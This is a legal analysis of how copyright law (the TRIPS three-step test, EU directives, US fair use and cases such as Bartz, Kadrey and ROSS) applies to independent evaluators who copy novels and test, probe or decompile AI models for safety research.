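The judgment concerned private copying, but a court could apply its reasoning about piracy and lost sales to a research exception, however valuable the research. This is a risk for evaluators because an online pirate library would be the easiest source of 200 novels in digital form.

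A few months later, the Court decided *Ulmer*, about a German university library that had digitized a textbook for visitors to read on terminals in the building. The directive allows libraries to show works on such terminals, and the Court held that this includes a right to digitize them, though not a library's whole collection. *Copyright exceptions and user rights in Case C-117/13 Ulmer* (2014) connects that limit to the three-step test. The German rule passed the test because the library could not show more copies at once than it had bought and had to pay for the use. An evaluator could borrow this approach by buying each novel and using no more copies at once than it owns.

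The Court does not apply the test in every copyright case. In April 2026 it ruled again in the dispute over the Kraftwerk sample and defined the exception for pastiche. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) describes the exception as a way to balance copyright with freedom of the arts. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) observes that the Court did not explicitly consider the three-step test and instead limited the exception through the meaning of "pastiche". An evaluator therefore cannot predict whether a court will treat the test as a separate requirement.

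### A sample clause for safety evaluation

Suppose a legislature proposed this exception:

> A person with lawful access to a work may copy it, as far as necessary, solely to test whether an AI model behaves in a harmful, unreliable or unlawful way. They may not use the copies to train a model. They may share the copies with people who check the results, and may publish short extracts that readers need to understand the findings.

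#### Is it a special case?

The clause names one purpose. "Harmful" and "unreliable" are broad words, but they are probably clear enough, since the WTO panel accepted the phrase "a kind commonly used in private homes".

The number of users is a bigger problem. Independent evaluators are a tiny fraction of everyone who copies books, but "a person" also includes every AI developer. A large developer tests its models constantly, so it could keep a permanent library of novels and call it all test material. The ban on training prevents the worst abuse. A cautious legislature could also limit the clause to independent evaluators or make commercial developers pay, as the Stockholm conference suggested for industrial photocopying.

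A clause that was too wide would still fail the three-step test, however important AI safety is, because the panel treated lawmakers' stated purpose only as evidence of an exception's scope.

#### Does it conflict with normal exploitation?

Novelists sell books mainly to readers. An evaluator who buys each book and keeps the copy on a secure computer takes no readers away from the novelist. Publishing a test set could do so if its extracts were long enough to replace the book, but short extracts are unlikely to have that effect. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* treats substitution as relevant to the three-step test when an AI output serves the same function as the original work, and the same reasoning would apply to a published test set.

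Lost licensing income is harder to assess. *Fair Use*, an article by the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners, reports that AI companies and right holders are reaching more license agreements. Authors could argue that licenses for testing will follow. The WTO panel's reasoning partly supports this argument, since the absence of a market today does not prove that none will develop. Authors would still have to show that such a market is plausible and that the gains would be significant. The gains might be significant if every large developer paid fees, but probably not if only a few non-profits did.

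Some works exist only for testing. If a company writes difficult exam questions and sells them to AI developers, free copying for evaluation would take away its main source of income. The sample clause should exclude works that their owners sell for evaluation, because otherwise it would probably fail the three-step test.

#### Does it cause unreasonable prejudice?

A lost license fee counts as prejudice, but the prejudice is not necessarily unreasonable. If every fee an owner could have charged made an exception unlawful, no exception would pass the test.

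Damage to a developer's reputation is relevant here only if the developer owns copyright in something the evaluator copied, such as code. Suppose an evaluator copies the code, finds that the model gives instructions for making poison, and publishes the result. Customers leave, and the developer loses far more money than a novelist would lose from having a book copied into a test set.

The developer could point out that the panel did not limit "interests" to economic ones, but the panel read "legitimate" to mean justifiable in light of the reasons for granting exclusive rights. Copyright protects developers against people who copy their expression and compete with it. The customers here left because they learned a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. The loss should therefore not count, although the panel had no such claim before it. If the evaluator also released the code for others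 to run for free, the developer's resulting loss would be one that copyright protects against.

The clause would probably satisfy TRIPS with the exclusion for test materials. The EU would have to amend its closed list of exceptions to adopt it, and a court could still apply the three-step test to an evaluator who had met every condition.

### Is fair use a "certain special case"?

The case against fair use starts from the panel's definition, which requires an exception to have a knowable scope so that it provides "a sufficient degree of legal certainty". Section 107 introduces its examples of permitted purposes with "such as", so it excludes no purpose, type of work or type of user. Ricketson's study for WIPO raised this concern about the unspecified purposes.

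The Copyright Alliance's account of fair use strengthens the objection, although the group does not mention the three-step test. The group says fair use depends so heavily on the facts that "there can be no categorical exemptions", and concludes that foreign governments should not cite fair use to justify exceptions for AI. A treaty lawyer could go further and ask how an exception without categories can be confined to certain cases.

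Defenders of fair use can point to the homestyle exemption, which passed the test because American courts had applied it consistently, even though its wording was vague and it depended on a list of factors. The panel also refused to speculate about whether courts would widen it later. Fair use has a much longer record, dating back to an 1841 case. Its results are fairly predictable in some groups of cases, such as parody, and defenders can argue that each group is a special case defined by the courts. The market harm factor also covers much of what the treaty says about normal exploitation and prejudice.

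One weakness of the comparison is that the homestyle exemption applied to one activity in small premises, while fair use can apply to every kind of work and every exclusive right. Consistent decisions about parody are little help in predicting how courts would treat AI testing. The defense is therefore most convincing for uses that courts have considered many times and weakest for new ones. Safety evaluation is still a new use, because no US court has decided whether copying novels to test a model is fair use.

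State practice favors fair use. The United States has been a member of the Berne Convention since 1989, and no government has brought a WTO case against section 107. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants the US government to promote fair use and text and data mining exceptions through trade agreements. Its *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the Berne Convention as a foundation for copyright exceptions, but its examples are news reporting and quotation, which the convention mentions specifically, so they don't show that an open-ended clause is valid.

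### Reading the test as a balance

Some scholars think the whole dispute rests on too strict a reading. In 2008, Christophe Geiger, Reto Hilty and other copyright specialists issued a declaration, *A Balanced Interpretation of the “Three-Step Test” in Copyright Law*. Martin Senftleben and Bernt Hugenholtz were among its first signatories. It contains several proposals that would help evaluators:

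- Courts should consider the three steps together, in one overall assessment.
- Legislatures may adopt open-ended exceptions if people can reasonably foresee their scope.
- An exception does not conflict with normal exploitation if it rests on important competing considerations, particularly if right holders receive adequate compensation.
- Courts should take account of other people's interests, including fundamental rights and scientific progress.

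Under this reading, the public benefit of finding a dangerous model would count in the evaluator's favor, whereas the WTO panel gave such purposes almost no weight. The signatories argue that the usual approach is lopsided because the test prevents overly broad exceptions but nothing prevents overly narrow ones.

The wording of TRIPS is the main obstacle. Its equivalent test for patents requires states to consider the legitimate interests of third parties, but the copyright test does not. The scholars who signed the declaration call this an omission that courts should correct. A stricter reader would answer that the negotiators included the phrase in the patent article, so they must have left it out of the copyright article deliberately. The WTO panel also treated each step as a separate requirement, and the declaration does not bind a panel or a court.

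Geiger, Senftleben and the copyright scholar Daniel Gervais have since argued that legislatures can use the test as a model for flexible exceptions. A national law would state the criteria of normal exploitation and unreasonable prejudice, and courts would apply them to new uses, much as American courts apply the fair use factors. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2020) coordinated a proposal by 20 specialists for an international instrument on permitted uses.

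These proposals do not allow a court in Berlin to add an exception for AI testing. The declaration expressly leaves the EU's division of powers over exceptions unchanged, and *ACI Adam* rules out using the test to extend the list of exceptions. The proposals matter mostly to legislatures, which could adopt a flexible clause and defend it under TRIPS.

### Countries that combine the designs

Several countries outside the EU already have flexible clauses, and some combine them with specific exceptions.

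| Provision | What it permits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | Copying for computational data analysis, by anyone and for any purpose, including commercial ones | Lawful access; no other use of the copies; sharing only to verify results or for joint research |
| Singapore, sections 190 and 191 | Any fair use | Four factors similar to the American ones |
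| Japan, Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Any use that is not for enjoying the ideas or feelings a work expresses | Only as far as necessary; no unreasonable prejudice to the owner |
| Israel, Copyright Act 2007, section 19 | Fair use for purposes such as research and criticism | Four factors similar to the American ones |
| South Korea, Copyright Act, Article 35-5 | Any use, if no specific exception applies | No conflict with normal exploitation; no unreasonable prejudice; four factors |

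#### Singapore

Computational data analysis includes using a program to identify, extract and analyze information from a work. Comparing a model's output with the text of a novel fits that description well. If the three-person non-profit were in Singapore, it could copy all 200 novels in full for step (b). It would not need to be a research organization or check whether the authors had reserved their rights. A contract term that forbids this copying is void.

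The evaluator must have lawful access to the source. The statute lists bypassing a paywall as an example of unlawful access, so breaking an e-book's encryption would be risky. Knowingly using a pirated copy also generally disqualifies the evaluator.

In step (c), section 244 would let the evaluator give the test set to people who want to verify its results, but not post the passages for everyone. The evaluator could then argue that posting them is fair use. Having both provisions is an advantage because the specific one settles most of the copying in advance, while fair use remains available for whatever it leaves out. The contract rule would not help much in step (a), because the provider's terms restrict prompting, which the data analysis exception does not address.

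#### Japan

Whether Article 30-4 permits a use depends on whether its purpose is to enjoy the work. Reading a novel for its story is enjoyment, while measuring how much of it a model has memorized is not. The article lists data analysis as one example of a permitted use and covers others of the same kind, so an evaluator does not have to show that a new method counts as analysis. It applies to companies as well as non-profits.

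According to guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act does not apply if an evaluator has a purpose of enjoyment alongside the analysis. A published test set with long, readable passages could raise that problem. Article 47-5 separately permits minor uses of works when someone presents the results of computer analysis, which may cover short excerpts in an evaluator's report.

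The condition about unreasonable prejudice closely follows the treaty. The agency's example of such prejudice is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The sample clause needs a similar exclusion for commercial test materials. The article has no provision on whether a contract can override the permission.

#### Israel

Israel's clause names research as an example of a fair purpose, which gives an evaluator a better starting point than a clause without examples. In December 2022, the Ministry of Justice published an opinion that fair use generally permits the use of protected works for machine learning. Such advance guidance is useful, and other countries could issue it for safety evaluation without changing their laws. However, the opinion covers training but not model outputs, so it gives little help to an evaluator who wants to publish passages extracted from a model.

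#### South Korea

South Korea adopted its clause in 2011, in the legislation that implemented its trade agreement with the United States. The clause writes two requirements of the three-step test into national law. A court must find that the use does not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's interests, and it considers the four factors in deciding this.

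This makes the clause easier to defend under TRIPS, because the clause doesn't cover a use that breaches either requirement. The evaluator gains an exception that isn't limited to fixed purposes, but must be ready to present evidence about markets and lost income. Like an evaluator in Boston, it will usually get a firm answer only from a court.

Rosati examined the open-ended defenses in the United States, Singapore and South Korea and concluded that none of them fully covers unlicensed AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), which compares the EU, the United States, Japan and China, likewise found surprisingly high risk in the United States. Both studies concern developers who use works to build products. An evaluator who copies the same works to check a finished model has a stronger case on market harm, but no court in any of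 these countries has confirmed this.

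## How US fair use would treat a safety evaluation

Suppose a novelist sues the Boston non-profit over its copies of her book. The evaluator can reply that the copying was fair use under section 107 of the US copyright statute, which gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples. A safety evaluation is usually research and often criticism too, but that does not settle the case. The court has to weigh four factors:

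1. Purpose and character: why and how the defendant used the work, and whether the use was commercial or served nonprofit education
2. Nature: what kind of work it is, such as a novel or a computer program
3. Amount: how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part is
4. Market harm: whether the use reduces the work's value or harms its existing or potential market

Fair use is a defense, so the evaluator has to prove it. The result may differ between works used in the same project, because a developer's code and a novel are different kinds of work with different markets.

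### Purpose and character

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court considered 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court asked whether the new song merely replaced the original or was "transformative", meaning that it added something new with a further purpose or different character. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

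*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) made this test harder to meet. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine for $10,000 to illustrate a story about Prince. Goldsmith licensed her photographs to magazines for the same purpose. The Court held that the first factor favored Goldsmith because the two uses had essentially the same purpose, the foundation's use was commercial, and the portrait's new style or message did not outweigh those facts.

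The Court in *Warhol* judged only the magazine license and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could fairly make the portraits or hang them in a museum. An evaluator must therefore justify each use separately, since posting a copy online may not be fair use even if making it to run a test was.

An evaluator uses novels for a different purpose than readers do, because it compares the text with a model's output instead of reading for the story. It still has to explain why it needed these particular novels. A parodist has to borrow from the song she mocks, but someone who borrows a song to mock something else needs another reason for using it. The evaluator is like the second borrower because it is examining the model, not the novels.

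The evaluator has a good reason to copy the novels in step (b), because checking whether a model has stored a novel requires the novel's text. An evaluator that copied the same novels to test reading comprehension would have a weaker reason, since it could use books that are out of copyright or write its own passages.

### Nature of the work and amount used

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) helps an evaluator that copies a developer's software. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java platform so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected those lines, then held that the copying was fair. The lines organized tasks for programmers and were further from the creative core of copyright than most code. They also made up only 0.4 percent of the 2.86 million lines in question. The Court also considered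 the public benefits of the copying, so an evaluator has reason to present evidence that its tests find real dangers. Earlier reverse-engineering cases also support an evaluator that copies software.

Novels are highly creative, so the second factor favors the novelist. In *Campbell*, however, the Court found this factor unhelpful because parodies nearly always copy well-known creative works. A test for memorized novels likewise has to use novels, so the factor may carry little weight here too.

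Under *Campbell*, the third factor is whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose. A test that covers every passage of a novel needs the complete text. An evaluator that samples only twenty passages from each book does not, and should be able to explain why if it keeps the rest.

### Market harm and criticism

The fourth factor concerns market harm from substitutes. In *Campbell*, the Court compared a devastating parody to a harsh theater review. Either may destroy demand for the original, but copyright offers no remedy because neither replaces it. The Court also observed that creators are unlikely to license attacks on their own work, so a parodist does not deprive them of license fees.

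For the Boston evaluator, *Campbell* therefore supports the view that a developer's lost sales do not count as market harm when they result from a report showing that its model is dangerous. The WTO panel never had to decide this point.

The principle doesn't protect everything that accompanies the criticism. 2 Live Crew's song was both a parody and a rap song, and the Court sent the case back for evidence about the market for ordinary rap versions. Similarly, the passages in a published test set support the evaluator's findings, but other developers can also use them as free test material. If authors license passages for testing, the set might reduce their licensing income.

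### The Copyright Office's 2024 analysis

The U.S. Copyright Office had to apply the fair use factors to "AI trustworthiness research" because it could recommend the requested exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks only if the research was lawful. Supporters of the request included a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group for security research. Several organizations of copyright owners opposed it, including the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

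| Factor | Researchers' arguments | Opponents' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The work finds and helps correct flaws. The resulting papers are entirely different from the systems tested, and the use is non-commercial. | The proposal was not limited to non-commercial users, who could exploit creative content once they had access to it. |
| Nature | The research concerns functional code. | If the proposal covered DVD players, streaming services and video games, it would reach creative works. |
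| Amount | Researchers need to reproduce only small portions of a system, although they may access significant portions. | None |
| Market | A research paper doesn't replace an AI system, and correcting flaws makes the system more valuable. | Harm is possible if researchers expose creative works. |

The Office first narrowed the proposal to hosted systems that researchers test without the provider's permission. That removed many of the opponents' concerns, which were about DVDs and other media. The Office then found it unclear whether the researchers had infringed at all, but concluded that all four factors would favor fair use if they had.

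The researchers' market argument was narrower than it needed to be. Research that exposes a flaw with no known fix could permanently reduce the system's value. Under *Campbell*, the researchers would still have a good defense, because the loss would come from criticism.

The Office's conclusion helps support step (a), but it has limited weight. It is advice to the Librarian of Congress in a proceeding about digital locks, and a judge may adopt or ignore it. The Office spent about two pages reporting the arguments and decided between them in one sentence. It also called the record "thin" on which copyrighted works the researchers were accessing.

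Its reasoning does not apply well to steps (b) and (c). The researchers copied small portions of functional code, whereas the Boston evaluator copies up to 200 complete novels and publishes passages from them. The first factor should still favor the evaluator, but the second does not, and the third and fourth depend on how it runs the test and what it publishes.

### What the recent AI rulings add

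The recent cases all concern companies that copied works to build products. A novelist would probably sue the Boston non-profit in Massachusetts, where the judge must follow the Supreme Court's decisions but not the rulings discussed below.

#### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two federal judges in California ruled on book authors' claims in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training of its Claude models "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books.

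Alsup considered the sources of the books separately. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and discarded the originals. He held that this was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

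The ruling suggests that the Boston evaluator could buy and scan printed copies of novels it can't get as unencrypted e-books, since scanning paper involves no digital lock. To stay close to the facts of *Bartz*, it should keep one digital copy of each novel, discard the paper copy and share neither.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he ruled for Meta mainly because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory called market dilution. He treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its training, whereas Alsup judged the acquisition of a pirate library separately.

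Market dilution is a smaller legal risk for an evaluator than for a developer, because a memorization test doesn't produce novels for sale. An evaluator could also cite *Kadrey* as evidence that extraction tests have public value. In that case, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the company's Llama models repeat the authors' books and never obtained more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria relied on this result.

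Both judges rejected the argument that authors were harmed by losing fees for licensing their books as training data, because if that loss counted, every fair use would cause harm. An evaluator could give the same reply to a novelist who claims to have lost a fee for the use of a novel as test material.

#### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The case ROSS Intelligence lost is less favorable. The company built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, many with questions based on headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Headnotes are the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. ROSS's users saw only the opinions, which copyright does not protect.

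On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms had switched.

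The trial judge had reached the same result in 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he followed *Warhol* on the first factor and gave weight to the fact that ROSS's product was commercial and competing. He found that the second and third factors favored ROSS, partly because the public never saw the headnotes, but he considered those factors less important. An evaluator that copies whole novels and publishes only its measurements could also argue, on the third factor, that the public never sees the copied text.

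On market harm, however, the trial judge differed from the California judges. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that he found "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters used the data to train its own tools. If a court applied this to testing, a novelist could claim harm to a market for test passages, even though that market doesn't yet exist.

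Five months before the ROSS decision, the same appeals court favored UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes and had republished, word for word, technical standards that the codes incorporate. According to Sterne Kessler, the court thought this was probably fair use because UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and the standards' owner had not proved that it lost its market. An evaluator that publishes findings and sells no substitute for the works it copied resembles UpCodes more than ROSS.

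Interest groups disagree about the ROSS decision. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view for the Copyright Alliance. Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, calls the ruling a disservice to the doctrine in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The court distinguished ROSS's system from generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

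#### The *New York Times* and other cases against OpenAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the case is now grouped with others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training the AI models was fair use. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. The Authors Guild, a party to one of the related cases, reported in late November in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the written arguments in that case were complete and that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

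The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It holds that training was probably fair, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

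If Stein accepts that distinction, evaluators would have stronger support for copying novels to analyze them than for publishing passages from them. A ruling only on training would help with step (b) but leave step (c) uncertain.

A separate case in California shows why evaluators should keep clear records of outputs. Music publishers including Universal sued Anthropic in 2023 over its use of song lyrics to train Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in October 2026, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI outputs at issue and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". An evaluator should be able to tell a court which outputs contained protected text, how long the passages were and which ones it published.

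### How funding changes the analysis

The cases apply differently to a non-commercial evaluator, a company that sells audits, and an evaluator working for a rival of the tested developer.

| Case | Non-commercial evaluator | Commercial evaluator | Evaluator paid by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Good motives may not excuse a library of pirated books | Profit does not rule out fair use | The rival's own book collection is a safe source only if the rival obtained it lawfully |
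| *Kadrey* | Causes little market harm if it publishes only findings | Similar, unless it sells the copied passages | Market harm becomes an issue if the rival trains on the copies |
| *ROSS* | Easy to distinguish, because there is no competing product | Should show that its audits do not replace the works it copied | High risk if the rival builds a competing product from copied material |
| OpenAI cases (undecided) | A win for OpenAI would support copying for analysis | The same win would help more, since OpenAI is also a business | It might not excuse passing copied material to the rival |

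Selling audits weakens a fair use defense less than it may seem. Google, Anthropic and Meta all had commercial aims and still won on fair use for at least some of their uses. Under *Warhol*, a commercial aim is most damaging when the use also shares the original's purpose. Clients buy audit reports to find out whether a model is safe, which is a different purpose from that of a novel.

Payment from a rival matters most when the evaluator copies the tested developer's code. If the rival receives only a report, the evaluator can rely on *Campbell*, because a competitor's payment does not turn criticism into a substitute for the work criticized. If the rival also receives the code and uses it to improve its own model, the case starts to resemble *ROSS*. The developer would look for emails and advertisements showing that the rival wanted to replace the developer's product.

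The evaluator can reduce this risk before testing starts. Its contract could give the rival the findings but no copied code or novels, and ban their use in training. The evaluator could also insist on publishing its results whether or not they suit the rival. These terms would not guarantee a win, but they would give the court evidence that the purpose was testing.

### The cost of relying on fair use

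An evaluator can ask a court to declare its use lawful without waiting to be sued, but only once there is a real dispute, for example after a publisher has threatened to sue. The evaluator still has to pay for the litigation.

ROSS's experience shows how long this can take. It closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*), and the appeals court ruled five years later. In 2023 the trial judge, Bibas, largely left the dispute for a jury, but in 2025 he revised that opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of its motion (Bibas, 2025). Even a well-advised evaluator might therefore misjudge its position.

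#### Statutory damages for 200 novels

A copyright owner can claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits. Both would probably be small in step (b) if the evaluator had bought every book and earned nothing. An owner who registered the work in time can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of the copyright statute sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful and as little as $200 if it was innocent.

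| Finding | Per novel | 200 novels |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $40,000 |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 | $150,000 |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 | $6 million |
| Willful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $30 million |

These figures rest on four assumptions:

- The owners registered every novel before the copying began, or within three months of first publication.
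- Each novel counts as a separate work. (A court treats all the parts of an anthology as one.)
- All the owners sue and choose statutory damages, and the evaluator loses on every novel.
- The non-profit and its staff are jointly liable, so the court makes one award per novel.

The number of copies does not change the range, so ten backups of a novel still lead to one award, although a court may consider them when it chooses the amount. The range depends on how many claimants sue. If a single publisher sued over 20 of the novels, the ordinary range would be $15,000 to $600,000.

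The $200 minimum is unlikely to apply. The evaluator would have to show that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, and a copyright notice in the book generally defeats that argument. The willful maximum is also unlikely if the evaluator reasonably believed its use was fair. A written legal assessment from before the project began would help prove that belief. For an evaluator that acted in good faith and lost on all 200 novels, $150,000 is therefore a more realistic minimum than $40,000. At the average rate of the Anthropic settlement, the total would be $600,000.

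The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, but an evaluator cannot count on this when deciding whether to defend the case. The copyright owner can also ask for an injunction against further copying or publication.

#### Who can avoid statutory damages

Section 504(c)(2) protects some people who make an honest mistake about fair use. The court must reduce statutory damages to zero if the infringer believed, on reasonable grounds, that the use was fair, and meets both of these conditions:

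- The infringer is a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive, or an employee or agent of one who was acting within the scope of their employment.
- The infringement consisted of reproducing the work.

A university researcher who ran step (b) as part of her job could therefore avoid statutory damages even if a court later held that the copying was not fair use. The rule would not clearly protect her in step (c), because posting the test set may also infringe the rights to distribute and display the novels. She could still face an injunction and a claim for actual losses.

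The Boston non-profit probably does not qualify. It has no tie to a university, and charitable status alone does not make it an educational institution, a library or an archive. It could ask a university to have its own staff do the copying, which would bring that part of the project closer to meeting the rule. Hiring a professor as an outside adviser would not be enough, because she would not be copying the novels as part of her university job.

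## Running, probing and taking apart the model as software

A developer can sue an evaluator for copying its software, even if the evaluator copies no other copyrighted work. Running a program copies it into the computer's memory, and taking it apart makes more copies. In the EU, a separate directive covers these acts and includes a right to test programs, which a license cannot take away. The United States has no equivalent right. American courts have accepted copying a program to study it as fair use, but they have also let developers ban such study by contract.

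### What the EU software directive permits

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) protects computer programs as literary works. It consolidated a 1991 directive, so rulings on the older text remain relevant. Article 4 gives the owner control over copying, including the copying needed to load, run or store the program, and over translating or altering it. Copyright does not cover the ideas and principles behind a program, but often the only way to discover them is to run it. The directive therefore limits the owner's control:

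| Provision | Who can use it | What it permits | Can a contract remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | A lawful acquirer | Copying and altering the program where its intended use requires this, including to correct errors | Partly |
| Article 5(3) | Anyone with a right to use a copy | Observing, studying or testing how the program functions, while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to do | No |
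| Article 6 | Anyone with a right to use a copy, or a person they authorize | Decompiling the parts needed to make an independently created program work with other programs | No |

Decompiling means translating a program's machine-readable code back into something like the source code its programmers wrote. Article 8 voids contract terms that conflict with Article 5(3) or Article 6.

Unlike the optional research exception in the 2001 directive, Article 5(3) is mandatory for every member state and has no non-commercial condition, so a company that sells audits can also rely on it. Article 6 repeats two parts of the three-step test, but Article 5(3) does not mention the test. Sections 69d and 69e of the German copyright act contain these rights, and section 69g voids conflicting contract terms.

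### A license cannot dictate the purpose of a test

The leading case on Article 5(3) is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012). SAS Institute had spent 35 years developing statistical software, and its customers wrote their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming built a competing system that could run those programs. It bought copies of a "Learning Edition" to learn how the original behaved, accepted a license that allowed only non-production use, and then used the copies for purposes outside that license. Nothing established that World Programming had seen or decompiled SAS's source code.

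The Court held that copyright in a program does not protect its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. Protecting functionality would let an owner monopolize ideas. The Court also held that an owner cannot use a license to stop a licensee from studying a program for a purpose the license does not allow, as long as the licensee performs only acts the license covers and the loading and running needed to use the program.

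If a company may test a program to compete with it, an evaluator should be able to test one to see whether it is dangerous. The evaluator must still stay within the acts the license covers. If the license allows installation on one machine, testing does not entitle the evaluator to install the program on ten. The evaluator also must not infringe the owner's exclusive rights, so its report can describe how the program behaves but may need another exception to reprint the code.

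### Decompiling to correct errors

*Top System v Belgian State* (2021) concerned SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment agency. Top System had supplied SELOR with software that developed errors, and the two could not agree on how to fix them. According to *Decompilation, defences and copyright*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, SELOR admitted decompiling the software but said it had done so only to disable a faulty function.

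The Court of Justice held that Article 5(1) allows a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. The purchaser need not meet the conditions in Article 6, as IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) confirms. But the purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and may not use the results for anything else. Decompiling is not necessary if the purchaser already has lawful access to the source code. A contract cannot prohibit error correction altogether, but it can provide that the developer will make the corrections.

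The Court defined an error as "a defect affecting a computer program which is the cause of the malfunctioning". A safety filter that lets through instructions for making a bomb could meet that definition. A hospital that bought the model could then decompile the filter to repair it. *Top System* does not cover searching for unknown flaws or publishing them, which is what an independent evaluator usually wants to do.

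### Whether the weights are a computer program

These rights apply only to computer programs. The directive includes "programs in any form" but does not define "program". A model usually comes with a small amount of code that loads the weights and runs them. Sousa e Silva regards that code as ordinary software but considers the weights a harder case, because they are numbers rather than text in a programming language.

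*Digital Future*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, states that a trained model's object code contains information that its source code does not. Wolters Kluwer's analysis of machine-learning models finds that they may count as computer programs and still fall outside copyright protection.

A developer can argue that "any form" is broad enough to include weights, but an evaluator can reply that weights are data that a program reads. *SAS Institute* gives the evaluator some support because the Court treated data file formats as a means of using a program, not as an expression of it. However, the Court was considering the formats of files, not their contents.

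If the weights are not a program, the developer has no software copyright in them, but the evaluator also loses Article 8's protection against contract terms. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site despite terms that prohibited this. The Court of Justice held that the user rights in the EU's database directive do not apply to databases the directive does not protect, which left Ryanair free to restrict use of its data by contract. A developer could use the same reasoning to enforce a ban on testing unprotected weights.

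The evaluator's best answer is that nobody can run weights without code. If the developer supplies both, a ban on testing the weights also prevents the user from testing the code, and Article 8 voids the ban to that extent. No EU court has ruled on this argument.

### Hosted, licensed and open-weight models

#### A hosted model

Article 5(3) protects a person who has a right to use "a copy" of the program. An evaluator who sends prompts to a hosted model has no copy, because the program runs on the provider's servers. The evaluator could argue that the directive requires only a right to use a copy, not possession of one, and that a customer has a right to use the provider's copy. The provider could reply that *SAS Institute* concerned a company that had obtained its own copies, and that a customer who only sends prompts does not load or store the program.

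The provider's reading is probably safer to plan around. Under that reading, the evaluator has no copyright exception but probably does not need one, since it has not copied the model. However, Article 8 would not void a ban on testing in the terms of service. If the provider also supplies an app that runs on the evaluator's phone, Article 5(3) covers tests of the app.

#### A licensed copy on the tester's machine

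Here the directive gives the most protection. If a hospital buys a model to run on its own servers under a license that forbids safety testing, *SAS Institute* still allows the hospital to test the software, and the ban is void as far as it prevents this.

An outside evaluator does not automatically share the hospital's right. Article 6 lets a licensee authorize someone else to decompile on its behalf, but Article 5(3) does not mention such authorization. The evaluator would be safer if it had its own license or if hospital staff ran the tests it designed.

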